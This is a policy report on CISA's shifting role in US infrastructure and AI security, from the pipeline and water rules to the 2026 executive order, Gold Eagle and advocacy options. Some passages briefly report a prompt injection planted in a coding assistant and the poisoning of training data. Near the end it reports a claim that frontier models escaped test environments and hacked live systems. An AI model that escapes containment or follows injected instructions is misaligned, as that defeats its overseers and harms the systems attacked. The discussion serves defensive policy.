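Before 2021, TSA had authority over pipeline security but relied on voluntary guidelines. In May 2021, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's systems through an old remote-access account that had a password but no multifactor authentication. The pipeline, which carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, was shut down for several days, and some gas stations in several states ran out of gas. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

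TSA issued its first binding directive within the month. The roughly 100 companies operating the most important pipelines had to report incidents to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator officials could reach at any hour, and compare their defenses with guidelines they could previously ignore. A second directive, in July 2021, required specific technical protections that CISA had advised on. TSA could fine companies that did not comply.

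Operators objected that parts of the second directive suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline, because updating that equipment can mean stopping the flow of fuel. TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022. Companies still had to achieve certain results, such as keeping an attack on office computers from spreading to the pipeline's controls, but they could propose their own methods for TSA to approve.

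The directives turned advice into requirements within weeks, but it is less clear how much safer they made pipelines. Attacks on Colonial's scale are so rare that several years without one would prove little. TSA also covered all the most important operators at once, so there was no similar group to compare them with.

### Water: an order that failed in court

In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, tried something similar. States already inspected water systems every few years. In a memorandum, the EPA told the states that these inspections had to cover the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs each system.

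Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new requirement without the public comment process the law requires, and that small utilities would struggle with the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never ruled on whether cybersecurity inspections were a good idea or whether the EPA could have required them through a proper rule.

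TSA succeeded where the EPA failed largely because Congress had given TSA explicit power to issue urgent security directives without a comment period. TSA also had an easier job because it dealt with about 100 companies, most of them large, while the country has around 50,000 community water systems, many of which have no cybersecurity staff.

About six weeks after the EPA's withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They were targeting a brand of device that many owners had left connected to the internet with its factory password, "1111". Staff switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. An inspection under the EPA's plan might have caught the problem, but probably not in time, since states would have needed years to visit every system.

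Some cybersecurity rules did apply to water systems. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. In May 2024, the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of that law. Many federal agencies likewise did not do what CISA's orders required.

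### When is voluntary help enough?

Voluntary help works best when an operator would benefit from a repair but lacks the knowledge, staff or money to make it, but it works poorly when the repair would cost the operator more than it is expected to save. Suppose a repair costs an operator *c* and lowers the chance of a serious attack by *d*. An attack would cost the operator *L* and everyone else *E*. The operator gains from the repair if *c* is less than *d* × *L*, while the country gains if *c* is less than *d* × (*L* + *E*).

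In a hypothetical example, a water utility can make a $60,000 repair that lowers the chance of a serious attack by two percentage points. An attack would cost the utility $1 million and its customers $9 million. The repair would save the utility only $20,000 on average, so the utility has no financial reason to make it. But it would save the utility and its customers a combined $200,000 on average, so it is well worth making.

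Whether CISA can help depends on what the $60,000 pays for. If $50,000 would go to specialists to find the flaw, CISA can do that part for free, and the utility then has good reason to spend the remaining $10,000. If all of it would go to new equipment, CISA's advice wouldn't change the utility's decision, and the utility would need a grant of more than $40,000, or an order, to act.

This helps explain the mixed results of CISA's programs. When a gang locks a company's files, the company suffers much of the damage itself, so it has good reason to act on a ransomware warning. A software maker suffers less of the damage when criminals use a flaw in its product to attack a hospital, and the pledge did little to change that. Colonial's customers and drivers who found gas stations empty were also harmed, but the company did not have to count that harm when deciding how much to spend on security.

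Operators don't calculate this carefully. Many underestimate the chance of an attack, and a warning can correct that without changing the costs. The owners who ignored CISA's ransomware warnings may have judged the repair too expensive, or the message may never have reached anyone who understood it. CISA can't know whether they needed more help or an order without asking them.

An order alone would not be enough for a small utility with no money or staff, and free help reaches only the utilities that ask for it or respond to a warning. In August 2026, after Iran-linked attacks that year, a new Water Watch Center began offering help to utilities. Teale (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. That is about one in every 500 community water systems.

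## What is CISA's role in AI security now, and why has it shrunk?

CISA takes part in most of the federal government's AI security work but leads little of it. In his executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told CISA to strengthen civilian federal networks against AI-assisted attacks. He put the Treasury Department in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws and let the NSA's director decide which AI models count as covered frontier models. By then CISA had lost about a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office.

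### CISA's AI work before the order

In November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*. The agency set itself five aims, none of which required new powers: using AI responsibly in its own work, helping to secure AI systems, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, cooperating with other governments and the public, and building its staff's expertise.

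Later that month, CISA and Britain's NCSC released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, backed by cyber agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines, which are voluntary like most of CISA's advice, cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems. They advise developers to consider likely attacks before building a system, protect the model's weights, and release the system only after security tests such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

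CISA appointed its first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, in August 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the JCDC published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to what companies should tell CISA about attacks on AI systems or flaws in them, and what CISA will do with the information. The JCDC had tested the ideas in two exercises with about 150 people from government, industry and other countries.

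CISA kept publishing AI security advice under Trump. In May 2025, CISA, NSA, the FBI and allied agencies issued advice on protecting the data used to train AI systems, since an attacker who tampers with that data may be able to change how a system behaves. In December 2025, CISA and its foreign partners advised operators of industrial equipment on how to add AI to it safely, for example by making sure a person can step in. But Lisa Einstein, CISA's chief AI officer, left in 2025, and the agency had still not replaced her in May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

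Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed CISA's parent department to set up an information sharing and analysis center for AI, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Companies use such centers to warn one another and the government about threats. For example, an AI developer that discovered criminals building malware that operates on its own could tell the center, and federal agencies could then alert hospitals and utilities. These centers normally serve a single sector, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first for a particular technology.

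Six months later, in February 2026, the center was still being planned. Nick Andersen, then CISA's top cybersecurity official, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies but that there was no timeline. He described the latest development as an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted the center designed well enough that companies would not feel they needed to create a parallel group. Trump's order in June did not mention the center.

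### Mythos

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos because it was unexpectedly good at finding ways to hack software. Anthropic gave a preview version to about 150 organizations that work on cyber defense so they could fix flaws before criminals or foreign governments found them.

Axios reported that CISA did not get access to the new model at first, although other federal agencies did. CISA warns the country about dangerous software flaws, but it could not test for itself how many more the model would find. Andersen joined early calls between the White House and technology companies about such models. One source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game", and another told Axios that Andersen had little influence on the process.

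It is unclear why CISA was not on the first list. Anthropic, which was running the preview, may have left it out, the White House may have made that choice, or CISA may have failed to ask in time. The report dates from May and doesn't cover whether CISA got access later.

### What the June order asked CISA to do

In May, Trump nearly signed an earlier draft of the order, which provided for 90 days of government access to powerful models before release. He rejected it hours before the planned ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The final version cut the period to 30 days.

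The text published by the White House gives CISA a different standing in each clause:

| Clause | Task | Who leads | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Directives and guidance to protect civilian systems | Homeland Security, through CISA | Leads |
| 2(d) | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury consults it |
| 2(e) | Finding grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | OMB coordinates with it |
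| 3(a) | Classified tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Joint lead |
| 3(a) | Deciding which models are covered | NSA's director | NSA's director consults it |
| 3(b) | Voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Joint lead |

Under section 2(c), CISA had 30 days to issue binding operational directives and other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems and start or expand programs that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. The directives and guidance also had to help others get access to security tools, including federal agencies, states, and small operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

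CISA released BOD 26-04, its new directive on fixing software flaws, eight days after Trump signed the order. It had probably started drafting earlier, since eight days is very little time to write rules for the whole civilian government. CISA's notice (2026) mentioned AI but not the order. Whether or not the order prompted the directive, CISA met the first aim well before the deadline.

BOD 26-04 does much less for the other two. CISA cannot use a directive to give a rural hospital an AI model. It would have to persuade a developer to offer the model and then persuade the hospital to use it, or find money for both. A small hospital may also need someone to act on the results, because finding 200 flaws in its systems is of little use if one technician has to fix them all in spare moments.

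Under Sections 2(e) and 2(f), OMB had to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, and the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, had to expand the cybersecurity part of a program for bringing technologists into government. Trump reserved none of the grants or recruits for CISA, and the order depends on money that Congress has already approved.

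### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

Section 2(d) addresses the problem of sorting through the software flaws that AI models find. If ten companies use powerful AI models to check the same piece of free software, they may find the same flaw and send ten reports to the few volunteers who maintain the software. The volunteers must then work out which reports are correct and which flaws are urgent. Meanwhile, a bank that uses the software does not know which of a hundred new updates to install first.

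Trump told Treasury to form a clearinghouse with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members would divide up the scanning, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the fixes. Treasury had to consult CISA, NSA and the national cyber director.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July, about two weeks after the 30-day deadline. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that officials feared attackers would use the new AI systems against hospitals, banks and energy networks. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws. The announcement did not say how many flaws members had found or fixed, and it said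 the program relied on "existing authorities and resources".

CISA seems to have a larger role in Gold Eagle than the word "consult" suggests. Wiley Rein told clients in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse together. The White House announcement quoted three cabinet secretaries and the national cyber director. The absence of a quote from CISA means little, since nobody from NSA was quoted either.

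Still, CISA's role shrank. Through its alerts and its KEV catalog, which lists flaws already under attack, it had been the government's central source of warnings about exploitable flaws. Axios described the draft plan for a Treasury clearinghouse as a shift away from that role. CISA still runs the catalog, but Gold Eagle is supposed to deal with flaws before anyone exploits them, and AI models now find such flaws in large numbers.

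*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts thought the government's promises about the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, were overblown, though they expected that it could help organizations decide what to fix first. Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them, because someone still has to write a patch that doesn't break the software, and every user has to install it.

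### Testing models before release

Section 3 of the order sets up a process for models with advanced hacking ability:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests.
3. NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting CISA's director, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
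4. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer than the 30 days before publication that Breaking Defense described.

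A developer can refuse to share its model but has no say in whether it is labeled a covered model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group Abundance Institute, complained that NSA decides using a test that developers "can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. The order attaches no penalty or duty to the label, but a company might still worry that customers or lawmakers would treat a covered model as dangerous or impressive.

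In section 3(c), Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licensing or approval system for new AI models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for such a system. It does not ban licensing, although people sometimes read such language that way. Congress, where members have proposed mandatory rules, could still create a licensing system by law.

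The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 60-day deadline. It refused to disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the tests classified but does not require the framework to be, and outside observers had expected to see it. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

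Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement, though a source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed it. Smaller AI companies did not know what the threshold was or who the trusted partners were. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot judge how much CISA contributes. The agency may help design the tests or may mostly approve what NSA's specialists propose.

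The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, noted that CISA shares responsibility for the tests even though it is "in tatters". As a joint lead, CISA needs specialists in both AI and hacking who hold high-level security clearances, but it had gone without a chief AI officer for much of the period when such models appeared.

CAISI, a Commerce Department center, already had much of what the testing would require. In May, it announced expanded agreements with AI developers. Under these agreements, developers often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and testing can take place in classified settings, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Experts from other parts of government can take part through a task force that CAISI runs. Yet in section 3, Trump only required the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department. On paper, CISA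 therefore ranks above the body with the most experience testing these models.

### A task force without CISA

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA seems an obvious candidate to join because it already has a legal duty to work with infrastructure operators.

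Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported the next day that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. CISA was still missing four weeks later. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' warnings that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA's help. The article specifically says that the agency "has been left out of public discussions" about the task force, so CISA's staff may be helping behind the scenes.

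The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On November 12 it discussed AI-powered cyberattacks, including how to get infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences (The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026).

Congress had already given CISA nearly the same problem in CIRCIA, along with legal protections for companies that report. If the task force creates a separate reporting channel, companies may have to follow another set of instructions during an attack. The task force could do some good by helping CISA finish its reporting rule and explain the existing protections. New protection from lawsuits would require another law.

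Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, is also the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, and in late November he became acting national cyber director. He therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, the White House's cyber policy office and the group that wants companies to talk about attacks. Companies that preferred CISA because it does not spy may be less comfortable with this arrangement, although Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and does not itself break into networks.

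### Staff, money and leadership

CISA had somewhat more than 3,000 employees when Trump returned to office and has since lost a third of them, or around 1,000 people. Some took buyouts and others lost their jobs. The departures continued in 2026 and included the agency's chief information officer, head of cybersecurity and head of human resources, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). In late August CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. The agency said it was removing redundant services, but it was also short of staff.

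CISA is now hiring again. Its plans have grown through the year:

- In May, Andersen told employees that CISA would hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" jobs.
- In September, about 250 new employees were on their way, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.
- In November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and CISA planned at least 600 more hires, according to Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*.

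If all of these people arrive, CISA will have replaced roughly the number it lost, but replacing the departed staff's experience will take longer. An industry source told Axios in May that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to give threat information to, and new employees need time to become utilities' regular contacts.

The administration's fiscal year 2027 budget, however, proposed cutting CISA by as much as $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, Axios reported. McKay gives a smaller figure from the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers: the request of about $2.49 billion is $386 million, or 13%, below what CISA received in 2025. The two figures are too far apart to have the same starting point. Either way, the administration was asking Congress to shrink an agency that was trying to grow. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the policy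 "deeply confused".

Congress may not agree. The year before, the administration had asked for a cut of $495 million, and Congress reduced the cut to about $300 million. In November 2026 the government was running on temporary funding through December 11, so Andersen had to recruit without knowing what he could spend in the new year, and applicants had to decide whether to join an agency that might soon cut jobs.

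CISA's leadership is just as unsettled. Trump's previous nominee for director, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months waiting for the Senate to act. Andersen has been acting director since February. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analysis company Palantir.

At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio compared CISA to "the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). The comparison suits an agency that mostly helps people who ask for help. He promised to study the gaps left by the cuts and to request more money if he found a need, but he would not say that CISA's budget should rise now. He also declined to say who had won the 2020 election and denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

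Those answers may keep him from getting the job. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold is a senator's notice that they will object to a quick vote. Senate leaders can overcome a hold, but that takes time, and they had only a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January.

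The White House has been changing its own cyber team too. Sean Cairncross left as national cyber director in November, and Clayton is filling in until the Senate considers Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House then said it was reorganizing how it handles cyber policy and operations, and also reported a cyber incident at the Treasury unit that tracks financial crime. Around the same time, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) promised a coordinated push to modernize federal systems.

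Andersen has tried to set a direction for CISA without waiting for a permanent director. In a November memo, he told senior leaders to consider a set of new priorities in every decision, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. A confirmed director could replace those priorities within weeks of arriving.

### Why did CISA lose ground?

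Trump's hostility to CISA goes back to the 2020 election. Chris Krebs, the agency's first director, said publicly that the election had been secure, and Trump fired him. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Krebs rather than with protecting dams and telephone networks. In April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that portrayed Krebs as a threat to national security. His administration then proposed the first of its large cuts to CISA.

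The hostility probably explains much of CISA's loss of budget and staff, but it fits the June order less well. A president determined to keep CISA out of AI security would probably not have made it a joint lead on classified tests. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which did not exist during the 2020 election, has also shrunk in Trump's second term, according to Sabin. Some of CISA's losses may therefore have come from a wider effort to cut the government. The best direct evidence of Trump's motive is one anonymous source.

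Former officials also point to lost capacity. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy for President Obama, told Axios that CISA would normally help the White House understand new threats but now lacked "the bench strength". James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told McKay that CISA no longer functioned. He had also told Axios that a secondary role was probably the best one could expect, so the two articles partly rely on the same critic. But CISA issued a demanding new directive in June, which an agency that had stopped functioning could not have done.

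It is hard to tell how much CISA's role has shrunk because it lacks staff and how much because the administration is hostile to it, since the administration chose to make the cuts. Officials who leave CISA out of a meeting because it has nobody to send may not share Trump's anger at the agency, but that anger may be why it lacks staff. Some experts questioned how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its old staff might not restore its influence.

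CISA's weak legal mandate is a less convincing cause of the decline. Its powers over private companies have hardly changed since 2018, and the two exceptions, the narrow subpoena and the unfinished reporting rule, added to them. Yet CISA was publishing international AI guidelines in 2023 and had only a marginal role in the discussion in 2026. A mandate that stayed the same or grew slightly stronger cannot by itself explain that change.

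CISA's mandate made its decline easier. Congress told CISA to coordinate a national effort to protect critical infrastructure but did not require the president to use it for every new problem. Trump could give the clearinghouse to Treasury without asking Congress or breaking any law. Regulators have more protection, because a president cannot simply hand their legal powers to another department. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that proposed a formal role for CISA in a new AI sector. That role might give CISA a firmer claim to be included.

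NSA's gains are the easiest to explain without CISA's troubles. To judge how well a model can hack, officials need people who are good at hacking and can compare the model with secret tools and methods. NSA employs many such people, while CISA has no offensive mission. NSA might have been chosen over CISA for this job even if CISA had been fully staffed and had a popular director. CISA also didn't lose the power to designate dangerous models, because nobody had that power before June.

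Treasury's role is harder to explain. The department is the sector agency for banking, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in the Gold Eagle announcement about protecting financial institutions. But the clearinghouse is also supposed to serve hospitals, utilities and software makers, and CISA had years of experience warning all of them about flaws. Legal authority does not seem to be the reason, because Treasury can regulate parts of the financial system but the order gives it no power over AI companies. A cabinet secretary's standing with the president may have mattered more than expertise or legal authority, though the order does not explain the choice.

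The White House gave the job closest to CISA's own to Treasury, another civilian department, and kept CISA on as a partner. CISA therefore did not lose the lead because the White House wanted only military and intelligence agencies to handle AI security.

The next year should help distinguish these causes. If lost capacity was the main problem, CISA should regain influence as its new staff settle in. If it has a full workforce and a confirmed director by late 2027 but still no visible role in the task force, Trump's attitude will look like the better explanation.

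## What can AI safety advocates gain from CISA?

AI safety advocates can realistically ask CISA for technical help for developers, warnings to infrastructure operators, and security rules for the AI that civilian agencies use. CISA can impose only the rules for agencies. For most of the rest it needs an AI developer's cooperation, so advocates will often have to persuade the developer as well as CISA.

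### Five requests within CISA's powers

CISA could grant each of these requests without a new law:

| Request | CISA's power | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Technical help on request; recommendations | The developer |
| Channels for reporting flaws in AI systems | Sharing information about flaws | Whoever finds the flaw, and the developer that has to fix it |
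| Warnings to infrastructure operators | Alerts and recommendations | Nobody, for a general warning; operators choose whether to act |
| Security conditions for AI agents on federal networks | Binding operational directive | No agency's consent is necessary, but the directive has to fit OMB's policies |
| Joint exercises with developers | Coordination and technical help | Every company that takes part |

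Protecting model weights matters for safety because a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring. A developer can ask CISA to review its defenses, though CISA has few testers available. Advocates could also ask CISA to improve its written advice. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI policy, calls on CISA and CAISI to publish updated guidance that sets minimum security levels for AI data centers.

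Such guidance would help most against ordinary criminals. The report cites a study by the research institute RAND that counted 38 distinct ways to steal a frontier model's weights. Some attackers can infer encryption keys from a data center's noise or power use, and the research needed to stop them is underdeveloped. Protecting the weights better would also not prevent distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. In April 2026 the White House science office warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation and told agencies to share information about them with companies.

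CISA's channels for reporting flaws suit some AI problems better than others. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that in July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. CISA knows how to handle a case like this because there is a product, a maker and a corrected version to install.

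A prompt that gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack would be harder to report. Retraining the model may only partly fix the problem, and publishing the prompt would show more people how to do it. CISA's KEV catalog would probably exclude such a flaw because it requires an identification number and a clear remedy. Advocates could ask CISA and developers to agree on who should receive these reports and when to publish them, building on the JCDC's 2025 playbook. Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, might also be able to take the reports. Insurance Journal reported that Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source AI models, whom a group of the largest companies might have left out.

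The easiest request is for CISA to warn operators, which it already does. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA under Biden, wants the agency to go further and work with AI developers to "find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities" before adversaries exploit them, Axios reported. For example, a developer might tell CISA that its next model is very good at breaking into a certain kind of industrial controller. CISA could then urge utilities to secure those controllers before the release. The developer would have to volunteer the information, and many utilities would still not act, as has happened with CISA's ransomware warnings. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure that operators' resources strongly affect how well they can manage the risks.

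Security conditions for AI agents are the only request on the list that CISA can turn into an order. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as answering email or changing files. A directive could make civilian agencies keep a list of their agents, restrict each one to the data it needs, record what it does, and have a person approve risky actions such as deleting records. Unlike most cybersecurity measures, these limits help with both of the dangers that concern AI safety advocates, which are an outsider hijacking the agent and the model doing something its developer never intended.

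Agencies might be slow to comply, since many missed the deadline for secure cloud settings. Advocates would do better to ask for a few conditions that CISA can check automatically than for a long list of principles. Companies that sell AI agents to the government would then have a reason to build in the controls, and might also offer them to other customers.

Joint exercises would require the least commitment from developers, but they could expose problems before a real emergency. Johnson writes that frontier models have already escaped test environments and hacked live systems on the internet. An exercise could begin with a model breaking into a hospital's computer systems during a test. The participants would have to work out who calls the hospital, who can shut the model down, and which records the developer will hand over. The exercise would probably produce a list of contacts and some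 agreed procedures, which companies could later ignore.

### The proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to go beyond such requests and make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector. In the group's August 2026 report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov define the sector to include the companies that develop models, the data centers that run them, the makers of specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It would also include power and communications lines built for AI data centers.

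The report applies four tests that CISA proposed in 2021 for recognizing a new sector:

- Its parts serve a common function.
- Disrupting it would do severe harm to the country.
- Existing rules do not manage its risks well enough.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

Kelly and Maksimov's best evidence concerns the second test. Many services depend on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect every service built on it. Data centers are also physically exposed. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In the United States, the substations that feed AI data centers are often lightly guarded, and replacing a large transformer can take months or years. Most AI data centers have backup power for only a short time.

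The first test is harder for AI to pass. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create a sector for space systems because, officials said, space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense. AI is also part of many sectors. The report argues that AI differs because space already had regulators, while no agency has comparable authority over AI, and because AI faces unusual threats such as weight theft and distillation. This argument does not address the overlap between sectors, which was the officials' stated reason.

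Under the proposal, the president would issue a national security memorandum that would:

- Choose a sector agency for AI
- Add AI to the national risk management plan, which the government updates every two years
- Have the sector agency develop security standards with other agencies and companies
- Bring AI companies together with operators in other sectors
- Identify the most important AI companies, so that they get help first
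- Direct intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with industry
- Let the sector agency coordinate financing and emergency economic powers to secure supply chains and speed up construction

Johnson reported that the group wanted CISA to lead the new sector. The published report asks for a sector agency without naming one, but Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and has experience with security problems that affect several industries at once.

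The report would also have CISA work with NIST to classify AI systems by capability, use and potential harm. It suggests that Congress have CISA set up a task force to audit the physical, digital and personnel security of AI data centers, and work with companies on "enforceable security standards". Kelly and Maksimov do not say who would enforce them. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects aggressive oversight of CISA's budget cuts and attention to AI guardrails. That could lead Congress to consider the task force, though Trump could veto a bill.

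### What designation would change

According to Johnson, a designated industry gets access to federal help that is often free, including incident response, security software, monitoring systems and real-time threat intelligence. It also gets priority when agencies decide how to use limited staff and money. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, said designation means the government has identified an industry as part of "a national critical function".

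Large AI developers would gain less than this suggests. They probably belong to the information technology sector already, so they can ask CISA for help, and they can afford their own security software. Threat intelligence is more valuable to them, because a company cannot buy what American intelligence agencies know about a foreign hacking group. Chemical companies valued CISA's terrorist watchlist checks for much the same reason.

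Designation would not make a developer test its models, delay a release or meet a security standard. According to the report, designation would bring the sector under CIRCIA's reporting requirements. Those requirements would probably cover the biggest developers anyway, but designation might extend them to some smaller laboratories or data center companies, depending on the final text of the rule.

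Assigning work to a sector agency does not guarantee that it will be done well, either. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that sector agencies submitted all of the first required assessments of AI risk, but none was complete.

Some advocates may also dislike the effects of designation. Kelly and Maksimov want the government to speed up construction, for instance by simplifying permits. By supporting designation, an advocate who thinks companies are building powerful AI too quickly would help them build it faster, in exchange for security advice that the companies could ignore.

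Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, either as a new sector or within an existing one. He doubts that agencies will easily agree on which of them should lead. Backers of space and cloud computing have also sought this status, and he compares the effort for space to "trying to find an owner". He predicts a turf war over AI, with the Commerce and Treasury departments as CISA's likely rivals.

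Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects designation to cover companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as data center operators. He thinks CISA is well placed to lead, but he warned against telling AI companies to "function like the other 16 sectors", because those sectors work so differently from one another. Neither man's forecast depends on CISA being chosen to lead, so advocates could get the new sector with another department in charge.

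### ANCHOR-CI, a faster way into the room

An AI developer may not need a new sector to start working with CISA. On July 1, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which CISA manages. Under ANCHOR-CI, companies and officials meet to discuss threats and recommend responses.

ANCHOR-CI replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had served the same purpose since 2006. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Some industries then shared less with the government. The oil and gas sector, for example, stopped passing on its cyber working group's findings, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

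The new framework has four kinds of council:

| Council | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Sector | One of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors |
| Cross-sector | Threats and dependencies that affect several sectors |
| Industry | Industries that span more than one sector |
| Regional | Risks in a particular part of the country |

A cross-sector council on AI threats would suit advocates best. A former CISA employee suggested one in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. It could include AI developers, utilities and hospitals, and CISA could create it without a presidential designation. Hayden noted that the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors.

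Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives, but CISA's director now has the final say on membership. This lets CISA assemble a group quickly during an emergency. It also lets a director exclude a company for poor reasons, so FDD urged CISA to publish clear eligibility rules. AI safety advocates may struggle to join because the councils are for infrastructure operators, officials, and "organizations with direct responsibility for cybersecurity" and related work, according to Smart Cities Dive. An AI safety nonprofit might have to work through a member company or trade group.

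Accounts differ on how well the framework protects companies that speak openly. FDD says it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it drops protection from liability, though they may mean different protections. ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's exemption from the law that makes federal advisory committees meet in public, but people can still request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Errol Weiss, security chief of a group through which health organizations share threat information, said the government still had to address the "legal exposures" that keep companies quiet. A developer whose model weights had just been stolen would probably want legal advice before describing the theft to a council.

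The framework lasts two years unless the department renews it. Kolasky told Johnson that it was an open question whether the new framework would improve on the old one.

CISA is also approaching companies directly. In November, acting director Nick Andersen said it had picked about 100 for talks on strengthening their systems. According to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026), officials first listed the companies that matter most to the economy, public safety and defense. They then kept those that also appeared in five to six years of intelligence on what foreign hackers seemed to value.

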